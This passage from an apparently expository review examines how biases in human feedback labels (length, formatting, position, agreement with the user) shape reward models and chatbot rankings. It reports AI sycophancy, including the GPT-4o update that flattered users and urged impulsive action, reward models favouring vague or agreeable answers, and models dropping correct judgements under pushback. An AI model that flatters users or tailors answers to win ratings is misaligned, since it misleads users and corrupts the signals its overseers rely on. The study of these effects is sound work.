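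In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.1, and recruited 162 people who reported medical training or experience. Participants answered exam questions, read a model's analysis and answered again. Overall accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. Among participants who were right at first, 10.3% switched to a wrong answer after an analysis that reached the wrong conclusion, compared with 5.6% after one that reached the right conclusion. When participants explained why they had changed an answer, they most often described the AI as a reliable or expert source. The experiment measured decisions rather than feedback labels, and it didn't vary the wording separately from the content, so it can't show how many of these people would have kept their first answer after a more hesitant analysis.

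### What an overall score leaves out

In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowers an overall quality score. One group of raters checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they were too rare for this to be strong evidence that they don't matter.

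A rater who gives a false answer a high score may have missed the error or may have noticed it and not minded. More time would help raters catch errors they miss, and clearer guidelines would help when they notice errors but don't mind them. There is some evidence that guidelines matter, because raters who had just checked an output for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than the scores of raters who hadn't. Raters at companies that provide a list of criteria may therefore neglect factual errors less than the raters in this experiment did.

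Scoring each quality separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked the mismatched answer as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their poor impression of its relevance lowered their other ratings, and a good impression from confident prose could presumably raise them.

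Operators of live voting sites have run into the same weakness. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena reports more than 82 million votes. Checking claims by hand is slow, and Arena accepts that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct, so it now offers a ranking that combines votes with a measure of factual accuracy. As of July 2026, visitors had to switch this ranking on themselves, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

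### Rewriting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to isolating single features. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user (the subject of the next section). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and then rewrite each answer with more of that feature. An answer about exercise, for instance, gained redundant phrases or turned into a numbered list.

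A rewrite makes other small changes besides the feature, so comparing it with the original would mix their effects. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the rewrite to take the feature out again, and compared the two rewritten versions. Both had been through the same process, so they should differ mainly in that feature. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided.

The researchers tested four reward models on the same pairs. All four had been trained on Skywork, a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The researchers also examined 2,500 of those training pairs to see which answer was labelled as better when the two differed in a feature.

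| Answer with more of the feature | Favoured by training labels | Favoured by raters on rewritten pairs | Favoured by reward models on rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 46% | 34% | 60% |
| Formatted as a list | 66% | About 90% | 90% |
| More jargon | 54% | 21% | 48% |

With 100 pairs per feature, each figure for raters could be off by up to about 9 points, but the two columns about people's choices still differ clearly. People favoured lists much more strongly in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. One reason is that ordinary answers differ in many ways at once. A preference for lists can decide between two answers with the same content, but it rarely changes the choice when one answer is plainly better. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that a feature is easier to notice in isolation.

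Raters disliked jargon that a model had added for its own sake, but the training labels slightly favoured answers that contained jargon. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with expertise, so answers with more of them may also be more useful. Using the experimental figure of 21% to predict production labels would therefore get the direction of the preference wrong.

### What training adds to the labels

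The last column of the table suggests that a reward model can favour long answers without having learned this from raters who preferred them. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60% of the rewritten length pairs, although raters preferred it in only 34% and the training labels leaned slightly towards shorter answers. Across these pairs, the correlation between extra length and being preferred was −0.09 for raters and 0.67 for the models. Averaged over all five features, the corresponding correlation was −0.12 for raters and 0.36 for the models.

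Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that training magnifies slight patterns in the labels. Suppose, for example, that labels favour lists 66% of the time among answers of equal quality. A reward model that learns this pattern gives lists a slightly higher score. The study counts any difference in score as a preference, so when two answers differ only in layout, the model prefers the list 100% of the time. This is partly a result of how the study counts preferences, but it can matter in practice too, since training a language model to earn higher scores can lead it to use lists wherever they score slightly higher.

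That account can't explain length, because the labels leaned the other way. It works even less well for vagueness. When only one answer in a training pair was vague, the labels favoured it about 4% of the time, but the reward models preferred the vaguer version in about 61% of the rewritten pairs. Something other than the majority preference in the labels must have contributed. The reward models were built from language models that may already have linked long, wide-ranging text with quality. Longer answers could also have been better on some kinds of question in the training data, though not on average. Or the rewritten answers may have been too unlike the training answers for the scores to be reliable. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

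Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the Skywork labels as human choices, but models may have supplied some of them, as happens in many preference collections. If so, those labels are weaker evidence about raters. The comparison between raters and reward models on the rewritten pairs doesn't depend on whether the Skywork labels are human.

Part of a reward model's bias may arise in training, and better raters wouldn't remove that part. Without collecting new human labels, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on the altered pairs. When they did this for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for the longer version fell from 60% to 45%, and their preference for jargon fell from 48% to about 23%. Both moved closer to the raters' rates.

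After the same extra training, the models' choices differed from the raters' on 17% of the list pairs, up from 13%. Before that training, the models had chosen lists about as often as raters did, so there was no excess to correct. A developer therefore needs to know how raters judge a feature before training a model to choose it less often.

### Style control on Arena

Live votes are closer to production labels, though visitors vote as they please and without guidelines. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the best-known method for separating style from content in such votes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

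$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. This is the first section's formula with an irrelevant feature, but it has several such features and one strength per model instead of a score for each answer. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes.

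LMSYS used four features: the length of the answer and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For length, it started with

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

which makes differences proportional. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for about 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but for 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale and published these weights in August 2024:

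| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer wins about 56% of otherwise even comparisons. An answer with one more unit of lists wins less than 51%. On the French site Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues' estimate for length corresponds to about 52%. The difference between the two length estimates shows that a coefficient from one platform can't be relied on to hold on another. It doesn't show that the effect has weakened since 2024, because the two sites had different visitors and models, and the analyses adjusted for different features.

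Adjusting for style reordered the 2024 leaderboard considerably:

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length has the larger weight. The effect on a model's rank depends on both the weight and how far the model's style differs from its competitors'. Many models near Claude 3 Opus on the leaderboard also had similar scores, so even a small preference can greatly change the rank of a model with an unusual style.

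Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena suspects that this comes from users who asked the chatbot to make fun of them. If so, a correction that treats tone as irrelevant would penalise models for following those users' instructions.

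Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking from the company's own chat application, which occasionally prompts users mid-conversation to choose between two answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, with ties making up some of the rest. These rates are unadjusted, so they also reflect which models write long answers. After Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most verbose models, fell from first place to fourth.

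Users on Scale AI's platform also favoured answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the preference. For instance, slower models may give better answers to questions that need more work.

### Why a length coefficient isn't a bias rate

In live votes, the longer answer usually contains something the shorter one doesn't, so the two differ in more than length. The regression partly corrects for this by estimating a separate strength for each model, so a model that is both wordy and good doesn't create a length coefficient by itself. The coefficient instead depends on whether a model does better when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's.

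That still leaves differences between answers from the same model. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Refusals are another likely source, because they tend to be short and Hosking's raters penalised them more than any other error. If refusals lose most of their comparisons, raters will appear to prefer longer answers even if they don't care about length. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible extra control, but didn't include them among its four features.

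In the LMSYS table, the weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also included length. Most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the fact that they tend to appear in longer answers. The weight for length could shrink in the same way if the regression included a good measure of completeness or correctness.

An invented example shows that voters with no bias at all could produce a figure like Arena's. Suppose that the longer answer is really better in 30% of contests, really worse in 10%, and equally good in the rest. Voters choose the better answer 80% of the time and pick at random when there is nothing to choose between the two. The longer answer then wins

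$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 56\%$$

of the time, which is what the coefficient of 0.249 implies for an answer one unit longer. Voters who had a real preference for length and saw answers of equal quality could produce the same 56%. The error can also go the other way. If long answers were usually padded and worse, a real preference for length could be hidden behind a coefficient of zero.

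In Bharadwaj's rewritten pairs, raters chose the longer version only 34% of the time when the extra words added little. Hosking's raters also preferred longer responses only up to the point where repetition became a problem. So the advantage of long answers in live votes probably comes largely from what they contain. But 34% isn't the bias rate for Arena. Paid raters comparing two short answers may notice padding that an Arena visitor skims past, and a long answer may impress people more on a subject they don't know well.

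Applying style control to training data improves the labels if length only impresses voters. If length brings useful detail, the correction removes some of what users value and favours models that leave things out. The votes would be the same either way, so LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Formatting would be easier to test, because a site could show the same answer as formatted text to half of its visitors and as plain text to the other half. The difference in votes would be a true bias rate, at least for anyone who considers layout irrelevant.

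### The answer on the left

Most of these difficulties don't apply to position, because a site can assign models to sides at random, so a surplus of votes for one side is a bias.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that votes from these contests favoured the answer on the left, but doesn't give the size of the effect. Bing's raters leaned the same way when they compared pages of search results. Arena added a term to its regression to correct for the bias in its text, image, search and document rankings.

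The changelog describes this bias as new, which suggests that Arena's usual contests hadn't shown it to the same degree. This may be because visitors open the usual contest to compare two models, while someone in the middle of a chat may want to continue it and click on the first acceptable answer. If so, thumbs ratings and pop-up comparisons in ordinary chat products should show more position bias than labels from paid raters whose whole task is to compare answers.

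Arena found a second bias in the same votes, which favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. This is harder to classify than position bias because users may prefer a familiar style for no good reason, but an answer that fits the conversation so far may also be easier to follow. Scale AI includes a comparable term for the model that the user was already talking to, and a fixed term that could absorb a preference for one side, but reports no value for either.

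### Rates that change with the models

Most of the controlled results above come from models that developers have since replaced. Developers choose new models partly by how well people rate them, which might make newer models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found an early sign of this. Across all their models, more assertive answers had higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of perceived quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, because the two models differed in many other ways. The comparison also shows that a model can get similar quality scores with less assertive answers.

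Public rankings give developers another reason to adapt their models to voters' preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models on Arena without disclosing it, and that companies had very unequal access to its data, which made it possible to fit a model to Arena's votes. A style that wins votes can then spread even if it doesn't make answers more useful.

Training a chatbot on raters' judgements can make raters accept wrong answers more often, so the rate of such mistakes measured on older outputs may be too low for newer ones.

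The effect of length or layout on the labels could also shrink over time. In the style-control formula, the weight $\gamma$ matters only when the two answers differ in style. Once most models have learned to write long answers with headers and lists, the style difference $z$ will be close to zero in many comparisons, and even a strong preference will decide few of them. A developer who wanted to apply LMSYS's 2024 weights to a 2026 preference dataset would have to assume that raters' tastes haven't changed and measure how much the new answers differ in length.

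## Agreement with the user: experiments, preference datasets and live product feedback

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked the question. Sycophancy means favouring answers that match or flatter the user's views, whether or not those views are true. Researchers mostly use the word for models, but it also applies to raters who give such answers better labels. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring sycophancy in models and criticised the field for not studying how people perceive it.

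In the choice formula from the first section, $x$ is now 1 for the answer that agrees with the user, and $b$ is the rater's pull towards that answer. As with length, swapping the answers' positions on the screen doesn't change $x$. But agreement also depends on the prompt, so a researcher can reverse it without editing either answer. For example, a user asking about a diet could say in one version that it works and in another that it's a fad. If raters' choice between the same two answers shifts with the user's opinion, the size of the shift is a bias rate. None of the studies below tested raters this way, so their figures need more interpretation.

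### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded. The second, which the researchers added after their 2025 preprint, varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

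The table shows how much higher the ratings were with the sycophantic replies, on scales from 1 to 7. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
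| Willingness to ask again | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Belief in being right | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |

The quality rating is the closest of these to a human feedback label. For the live chat, the width of the interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other one about 59% of the time. That is a moderate effect, about as large as the length effect on Arena. It isn't a forecast for preference labels, though, because each participant saw only one kind of reply. Someone who reads both side by side might notice the flattery, or might like it more by contrast.

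Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings therefore can't show whether people reward praise or punish criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to separating the two. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even at the expense of the facts, while the fourth had no such instructions. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version. In another, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on their emails.

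Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the model without special instructions. This suggests that disagreement lowers a chatbot's ratings more than additional flattery raises them. But the model without special instructions was already quite sycophantic. In separate tests on questions about language research, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version. Each experiment also had only about 50 people per version, so a difference as small as the one in Cheng's live chat could have gone undetected.

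When a simulated user pushed back, the accuracy-first version answered 82% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 60% for the uninstructed model. A developer who chose between the two by satisfaction ratings would have picked the less accurate one.

### What Anthropic's preference labels rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the bias in labels that already existed. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of a preference dataset that Anthropic had collected for training its models. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices from these features:

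$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} w_i f_i\Big)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. The weight $w_i$ measures how much feature $i$ affected the choice when the other features were equal. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

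No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though it did not rank first in every version of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so an answer that agreed with a mistaken user would have gained on one feature and lost on the other.

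Six points could overstate the bias, because users are often right, so an answer that matches their beliefs is often the correct one. The regression adjusts for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, so where GPT-4 missed an error, some of the effect of correctness would be counted as an effect of agreement. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers used a statistical prior that pulls every weight towards zero, especially the weights of features that rarely differ between two answers.

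They also ran an experiment in which the truth was known, using prompts where a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. Five crowd workers judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

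Errors were more likely in this test than in ordinary labelling. The researchers chose the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts as each sycophantic answer, which made the answers unusually persuasive, and the workers could not look anything up. Production raters who can check facts should do better.

The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Some of that 95% probably reflects a preference for fuller answers, since the sycophantic answers were more detailed than the bare corrections.

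### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

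OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

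OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, where a small share of users received the new model, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

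The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings will make a model more agreeable, and it will then score well with users. The expert testers knew OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy, and judged the model against those instead. In Coyne's terms, they stood in for the designers, while the thumbs were evidence of what users liked in the moment.

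OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before launches, and let qualitative concerns block a launch even if the numbers look good. User feedback also helped expose the problem within days, so users' immediate reactions may have differed from their wider opinion of the product.

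This is evidence, from a company with access to its own production labels, that the bias exists and points the same way as in the experiments. It doesn't show how large the bias is. OpenAI did not publish how often users gave a thumbs-up to agreeing and disagreeing answers, or what happened when it trained the same model without the new signal. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

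### Thumbs on Claude.ai

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, which added evidence from a live product. They searched conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one pattern, the chatbot emphatically confirmed a user's stories of persecution. In the feedback users submitted, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

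This fits the experiments, but the category is wider than sycophancy and includes writing a user's romantic messages word for word. The comparison is also between different conversations, and problematic ones were more common in personal areas such as relationships. People may rate a chat about their love life higher than one about a software bug, whether or not the chatbot agrees with them. To get a bias rate, Anthropic would need to compare ratings of agreeing and disagreeing answers to the same or very similar messages.

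In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, so a bias confined to these cases would hardly change the overall thumbs-up rate.

### Whose question is it?

People who rate a chatbot's answer to their own question have a stake in it. If the chatbot contradicts them, they have to either accept that they were wrong or decide that the chatbot is. A paid rater reading a stranger's conversation doesn't have that stake and may barely notice the stranger's opinion. The results of an experiment on users can therefore apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but not to preference labels from paid raters.

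Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, distinguish two reasons why a rater might reward agreement with the user. The rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer an answer that matches it. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers, because the rater then always shares the user's belief.

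An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people who hold a false belief choose the answer that supports it 60% of the time, and that people who don't hold it choose that answer 30% of the time. Users who state the belief themselves will produce labels that favour the false answer by 60 to 40. If 30% of independent raters share the belief, they will choose the false answer in

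$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 39\%$$

of comparisons. The same prompts and answers would then teach a reward model to agree in one case and to correct in the other.

The raters behind Anthropic's dataset were paid, but they had written the user's side of the conversations themselves, so the labels that Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed belong with users' ratings in this respect. However, a crowd worker who makes up a question for the job may care less about the answer than a real user would. The misconception test is a better guide to independent raters, and most people in it preferred the truth.

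Cheng's results give the conjecture little direct support. The effect on quality ratings was, if anything, smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, although the intervals overlap. But people discussed their own conflicts in a live chat and read a single written reply about the imagined ones, and these formats differ in many ways. People who chose their own conflict may also have been right more often than the Reddit posters. The researchers asked participants in the imagined disputes to answer from the poster's point of view, so they weren't outsiders either.

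A company whose labelling guidelines tell raters to imagine being the user asks them to do much what Cheng's participants did, which could give independent raters some of the users' bias. Telling raters to check the user's claims first would probably reduce that bias. Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture, but a company could do so cheaply by having the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of strangers label the same pairs of answers.

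### From a small lean to a sycophantic model

A bias of a few points in the labels can become much larger in the trained model. Shapira and colleagues show this with an idealised version of training, in which the developer starts with an existing model and makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward $r$. The training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{kr}$, where $k$ is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $g$ be 1 for answers that endorse it and 0 for answers that correct it. The share of endorsing answers then changes by

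$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\, e^{kr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{kr}\right]}$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's answers. The share rises if endorsing answers tend to earn the larger multipliers. When $k$ is small, the change is approximately

$$k\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the starting share of endorsing answers and $\Delta$ is how much more reward they earn on average than corrections do. If the starting model never endorses the belief, $p$ is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

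To see how large the effect can get, suppose the starting model endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers, and all endorsing answers earn one reward while all corrections earn another. If raters choose the endorsing answer over a correction 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.2 higher. The table shows the share of endorsing answers after training.

| How often raters choose the endorsing answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
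|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% | Under 1% |

A slight preference among raters for or against agreement would determine whether the trained model agrees or disagrees with users. The direction of a small bias can therefore matter more to a developer than its exact size. Actual training won't follow these numbers, because real rewards vary within each group and also depend on accuracy and style.

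Whether training on preference labels makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on how lopsided the comparisons are, as well as on how often endorsing answers win. In the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log odds of an endorsing answer beating a correction. Suppose endorsing answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the endorsement there is absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic. A reader of an experiment that reported only the 54% would expect the opposite.

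Shapira and colleagues then examined public reward models. For each prompt in which the user suggested something false, they generated 64 answers endorsing the suggestion and 64 correcting it, and compared the average scores. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of samples on these prompts and decreased on the others. The overall effect of a reward model on sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

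These scores don't prove that raters caused the problem. A reward model can favour a feature that people don't, as with length in Bharadwaj's rewritten pairs. Other stages of training also contribute. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but using the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms measured. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That further training includes imitating example answers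 as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

The formula helps explain how the GPT-4o update could go wrong even if users' ratings had not become more biased. A developer who combines several reward signals also combines their gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives endorsing answers 0.1 less reward than corrections and the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 more. If the thumbs signal counts for a fifth as much as the main signal, the total gap is −0.04 and training reduces sycophancy. If it counts for half as much, the gap is +0.05 and training increases sycophancy. The thumbs signal is equally biased in both cases, so nobody can infer a bias rate from the updated model's behaviour.

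Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse the user's belief, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example with raters who lean 55 to 45, the penalty would be 0.2. It would apply only to prompts where the user is wrong, so a developer would need to recognise false beliefs reliably during training, including those the user only implies. Training with a detector that mistook true beliefs for false ones would make the model contradict users who are right.

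## Unstable preferences: swapped answers, repeated questions and changed wording

Unlike raters who favor long or agreeable answers, some raters may have no real preference. They may pick an answer only because the task requires it, and might pick the other one an hour later. Experiments on choice blindness show that people often don't notice when their choice has been swapped. In the original experiment, Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and otherwise explained a choice they hadn't made. Wu (2026) repeated the swap test with preference labels in *Aligning to Illusions*.

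### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and had each of them choose between the two answers in 20 pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset. After ten of these choices, participants had to explain in writing why the answer they chose was better, with only one answer on the screen. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

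One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, which is what 200 independent trials would produce. But each participant did four trials, and all 18 objections came from 11 of them. Allowing for this would widen the interval to about 5 or 6 points on either side of 91%, though the rate would still be high.

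It is less clear that the participants were blind to the swaps. Wu had language models sort the explanations by which answer they drew on, and checked the results by hand:

| Content of the explanation | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 9% |
| Fits the answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped answer on the screen | 21% |
| Too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

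Participants clearly defended the rejected answer in only about a fifth of the swaps. In over a third, they gave reasons for their real choice although the page showed the other answer, probably because they wrote from memory and hardly read the page. Nine participants who never objected to a swap described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have thought it was a glitch that wasn't worth reporting in a paid task.

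Wu argues that it makes no difference whether participants silently noticed the swap, because a platform that records only the label can't detect this. But in an ordinary task the label is the choice itself, which these participants made before the swap. Production pipelines don't swap answers, so 91% is not a label error rate. A rater who would defend either answer afterwards could still have picked the better one every time. Wu acknowledges that professional tools often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

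The closest thing to a swapped answer in production is a software fault. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the release. Asking raters to review their recorded choices would probably do little to protect against such a fault.

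A company might collect written reasons to check that its raters choose carefully. In the experiment, explanations of unnoticed swaps were as long as explanations of real choices and took as long to write, so a reviewer couldn't have told them apart by either measure. A fitting explanation shows that the rater can find something good to say about an answer, but not that this is why the rater chose it. The reasons were still somewhat informative. Of the 111 explanations that contained no objection and were specific enough to trace, 69 matched the participant's real choice, even though the other answer was on the screen.

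### Language models that accept the wrong choice

Wu also ran a version of the test on 15 language models that could replace human raters. Each model compared the answers in 200 pairs and gave its reasons. In a follow-up message, Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the wrong choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over people, because their first reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had them state a choice without reasons, four models accepted the wrong choice significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

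Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly named the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median rate at which they gave in was 91.4%. A company that asks a model for one judgement and never argues with it would avoid both problems, so these rates don't measure errors in its labels either.

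### Asking the same question twice

Giving a rater the same item again is a more direct way to test how stable labels are. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, found such repeats in labels collected for other purposes by TREC, the NIST programme that produces expert relevance labels of the kind Eickhoff used as correct answers. TREC's raters had judged many nearly identical documents for the same topic, because websites have mirrors and news agencies resend their stories.

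The raters gave the two copies different labels in 15% to 24% of pairs in which at least one copy counted as relevant, depending on the collection and the number of grades. These figures leave out pairs that raters twice called irrelevant, so the rate for all repeats would be lower. Most of the changes were small. In the largest collection, 72% were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", and under 2% of all pairs went from one end of the three-grade scale to the other.

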